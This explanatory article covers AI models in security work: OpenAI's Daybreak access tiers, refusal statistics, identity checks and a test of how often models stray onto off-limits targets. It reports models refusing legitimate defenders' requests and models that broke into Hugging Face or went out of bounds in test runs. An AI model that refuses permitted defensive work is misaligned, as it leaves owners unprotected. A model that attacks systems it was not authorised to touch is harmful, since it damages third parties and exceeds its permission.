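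In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to work faster and at larger scale, but that this had not led to novel or sophisticated techniques. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can reach unpatched systems within hours of an announcement doesn't need a novel technique.

Ambhi Ganesan said on the podcast that both of Hwang's possibilities could be true at once, with agents introducing some vulnerabilities while security agents found and patched others. Suppose a company's programmers introduce 12 flaws a week, then start using coding agents, write three times as much code, and introduce 36. A security agent that catches half of them would leave 18, so the company would release more flaws than before even though it was also finding more.

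### Why a model may refuse to help the owner

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves defence and attack. The invoice company might check a repair by asking an agent for a script that tries to download another customer's invoice. A thief would ask for the same script. The model has no reliable way to find out who owns the website, because a thief could provide a stolen copy of the code and claim to be the owner.

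This is a problem for Codex Security, which can't reproduce a flaw if the model refuses to write the attack. Some early users of the CLI ran into such refusals. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* mentions users whose scans reported a flaw and then withheld the details, and a maintainer who had applied twice for access with fewer refusals and heard nothing back. The post argues that refusals will be harder for OpenAI to fix than the CLI's other early problems because they come from a policy decision. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, not just OpenAI's. These reports don't show how often a typical scan ends in a refusal.

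### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's approach is to check who the user is before relaxing the restrictions. It announced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, a month before launching Codex Security, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes how the programme worked in May. Approved users got fewer refusals when they looked for flaws, analysed malware or tested patches. OpenAI still blocked requests for stealing passwords, spreading malware or breaking into other people's systems.

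OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, which programmers use to build websites:

- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the attack, along with a vulnerable server on which to test it.
- When asked to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused.
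- GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live website and tested it on the local server.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was then a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The full version, released in June, was also more capable.

OpenAI introduced Daybreak on 11 May with three levels of access: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 10 August it renamed the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and added a newer specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, sorting findings and investigating break-ins. Red also covers authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems.

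OpenAI has since released several models and changed the rules. This is what OpenAI offered at the end of November:

| | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
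| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not available | Not available | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not available | Not available | Needs separate approval |

These rules weaken OpenAI's argument that defenders have the newest models. An independent researcher can normally get only Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can either use that model with standard safeguards or choose an older one that refuses less. A large security company with Red can use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

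*Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that on 12 November OpenAI introduced Daybreak Red Team, a tool that automates penetration tests. Its name is easy to confuse with Daybreak Red, which is a level of access.

### How OpenAI checks applicants

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device used to sign in, which makes it much harder to take over the account with a stolen password.

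According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and verifies its business through an outside service, Persona. OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible. For Red, the company must also require staff to sign in through a central company system. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must come from networks on an approved list.

Neither a contract nor a completed application guarantees approval. After approval, an administrator must still enable the reduced refusals, and in the Codex app the user must also switch them on.

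These checks are good at confirming who a user is and keeping strangers out of the account, but less good at predicting what an approved user will do. An employee of an approved company could, for example, ignore OpenAI's rule that users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch this, and an identity check at least makes it easier to find the person responsible.

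Customers of Codex Security Cloud get Blue as part of the hosted service. OpenAI says that this access doesn't extend to its other Codex Security products or to the API. If the invoice company scanned its repository in the hosted service and a programmer then investigated the same flaw with the CLI, the programmer might run into a refusal that didn't occur during the hosted scan. The company could avoid this by applying separately for Blue.

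### OpenAI's completion test

In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced security requests, such as getting past a login, gaining greater privileges on a computer, and combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

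Blue raises the rate by only half a percentage point because the test consists of requests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse. Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen requests but leaves the model's training unchanged. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a program that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user signed in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

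The test is therefore very little help in judging Blue's value for ordinary defensive work. If the invoice company asked for help tracing a missing ownership check, the screening might block the request even though the model would have answered it. In that case, Blue would help a lot. OpenAI would need a different test, made up of routine requests from defenders, to measure that benefit.

A model that completes a request may still do it poorly. In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to find a vulnerability in a repository, demonstrate it and write a report. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A team that mainly wants clear findings might be better off with Sol, the general model.

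The 95% figure is good for authorised testers, but an attacker who took over a tester's account would benefit too. OpenAI wrote the test and didn't publish the number of requests, but the gap between 2% and 95% is too large to be due to a few prompts. Because approval for Red substantially changes what a user can do, approving the wrong person could cause real harm.

### Wide access or tight limits

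Anthropic began with much tighter limits than OpenAI. Weeks before OpenAI introduced Daybreak, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities by itself. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic cited safety and national security and did not sell the model commercially. OpenAI had written that it wasn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its programme had grown to thousands of people and organisations by May.

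Tight limits on access leave fewer accounts to steal or misuse. If one approved account in 1,000 were stolen or misused, a programme with 5,000 accounts would give about five attackers access, while one with 50 would probably give access to none. Even one attacker with a permissive model could do a lot of damage, because the model can search many projects for flaws in the time a person needs to search one.

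The argument for wide access is that people without it still have to defend themselves. A group of 50 large companies would mostly protect their own products and customers. They might not check the billing software of a small water utility, or a library that two volunteers maintain. Limits on access also don't stop attackers from using open-weight models, so at best they delay attackers, and the delay helps only if defenders can use it to improve their security. OpenAI argued in June that these abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

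Security companies offer a compromise. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved partners can use Blue or Red for their customers, who don't get access to the model themselves. This reaches more organisations without giving each one an account, but the customer has to pay a security company. OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access may help some of those who can't afford to.

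The companies' policies have moved closer together since then. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers, with the rest to follow over several weeks. Riley reports that in October Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme around three levels of access, and that Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first. The companies now agree on restricting the most permissive models, so the dispute is mostly about how many defenders to approve and how soon.

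OpenAI is cautious partly because it rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest risk category in its safety framework. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, the category below. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not make all of Astra's security abilities equally available.

Restricting the specialised model may protect less than it seems to, though. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra, the public model, on most security tasks, but Irregular, an outside laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, much of the difference is in which requests the models refuse, and an attacker who got around Astra's refusals would have most of GPT-6 Cyber's ability.

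OpenAI also tried to make the specialised model less likely to attack the wrong target, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In a new test, OpenAI gave each model a difficult task, surrounded by services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and not at all when it also had safety instructions. This large improvement is a good reason to worry less about accidents, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest user who tells the model that somebody else's server is an authorised target.

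### How to tell which side is gaining

For flaws that are already public, the most useful measure is the time between the first working attack and the owner installing the fix. Suppose attackers used to need 10 days after a flaw was announced to build a working attack, and owners took 30 days to install the fix, so systems were exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the owners' time to 15, the exposure falls to 14 days. Defenders gain, even though attackers became ten times faster and owners only twice as fast. If the owners' time falls only to 28 days, the exposure rises to 27 days and attackers gain.

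In two August announcements, OpenAI says attackers are getting faster, but it gives no figures for how long they take to exploit a flaw or how long defenders take to fix one. The evidence on repairs is a little better. Public advisories for flaws on OpenAI's launch list show waits of between nine days and 28 weeks, but those waits end when a fix or advisory appears, and users may take much longer to install an update.

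OpenAI also publishes running totals for Patch the Planet, which had identified 1,885 issues across 65 projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches, or about 69%, but that is only about one accepted patch for every four issues. Some of the issues may be false or duplicates, and one patch can repair several, so the true backlog is probably smaller than these totals suggest. Still, the figures fit the worry that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

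Flaws that nobody has announced need a different measure, which is whether each new model finds fewer of them. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, repeated scanning and repair should gradually use them up. The Linux results don't show this yet. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber developed attacks for more than five times as many kernel flaws as researchers in a July study did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may be better, or the researchers may have searched for longer.

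A fairer test would use the same budget for each new model on the same projects, and count only flaws that were already in the code at the first scan. Researchers could then compare projects that fixed the reported flaws quickly with projects that didn't. They should also record which flaws attackers used, and whether the maintainers knew about them at the time. If attackers mostly used flaws that defenders had found but not fixed, money for patching would help more than a better scanner. If they mostly used flaws that no defender had found, that would be a strong argument for giving more defenders the best models.
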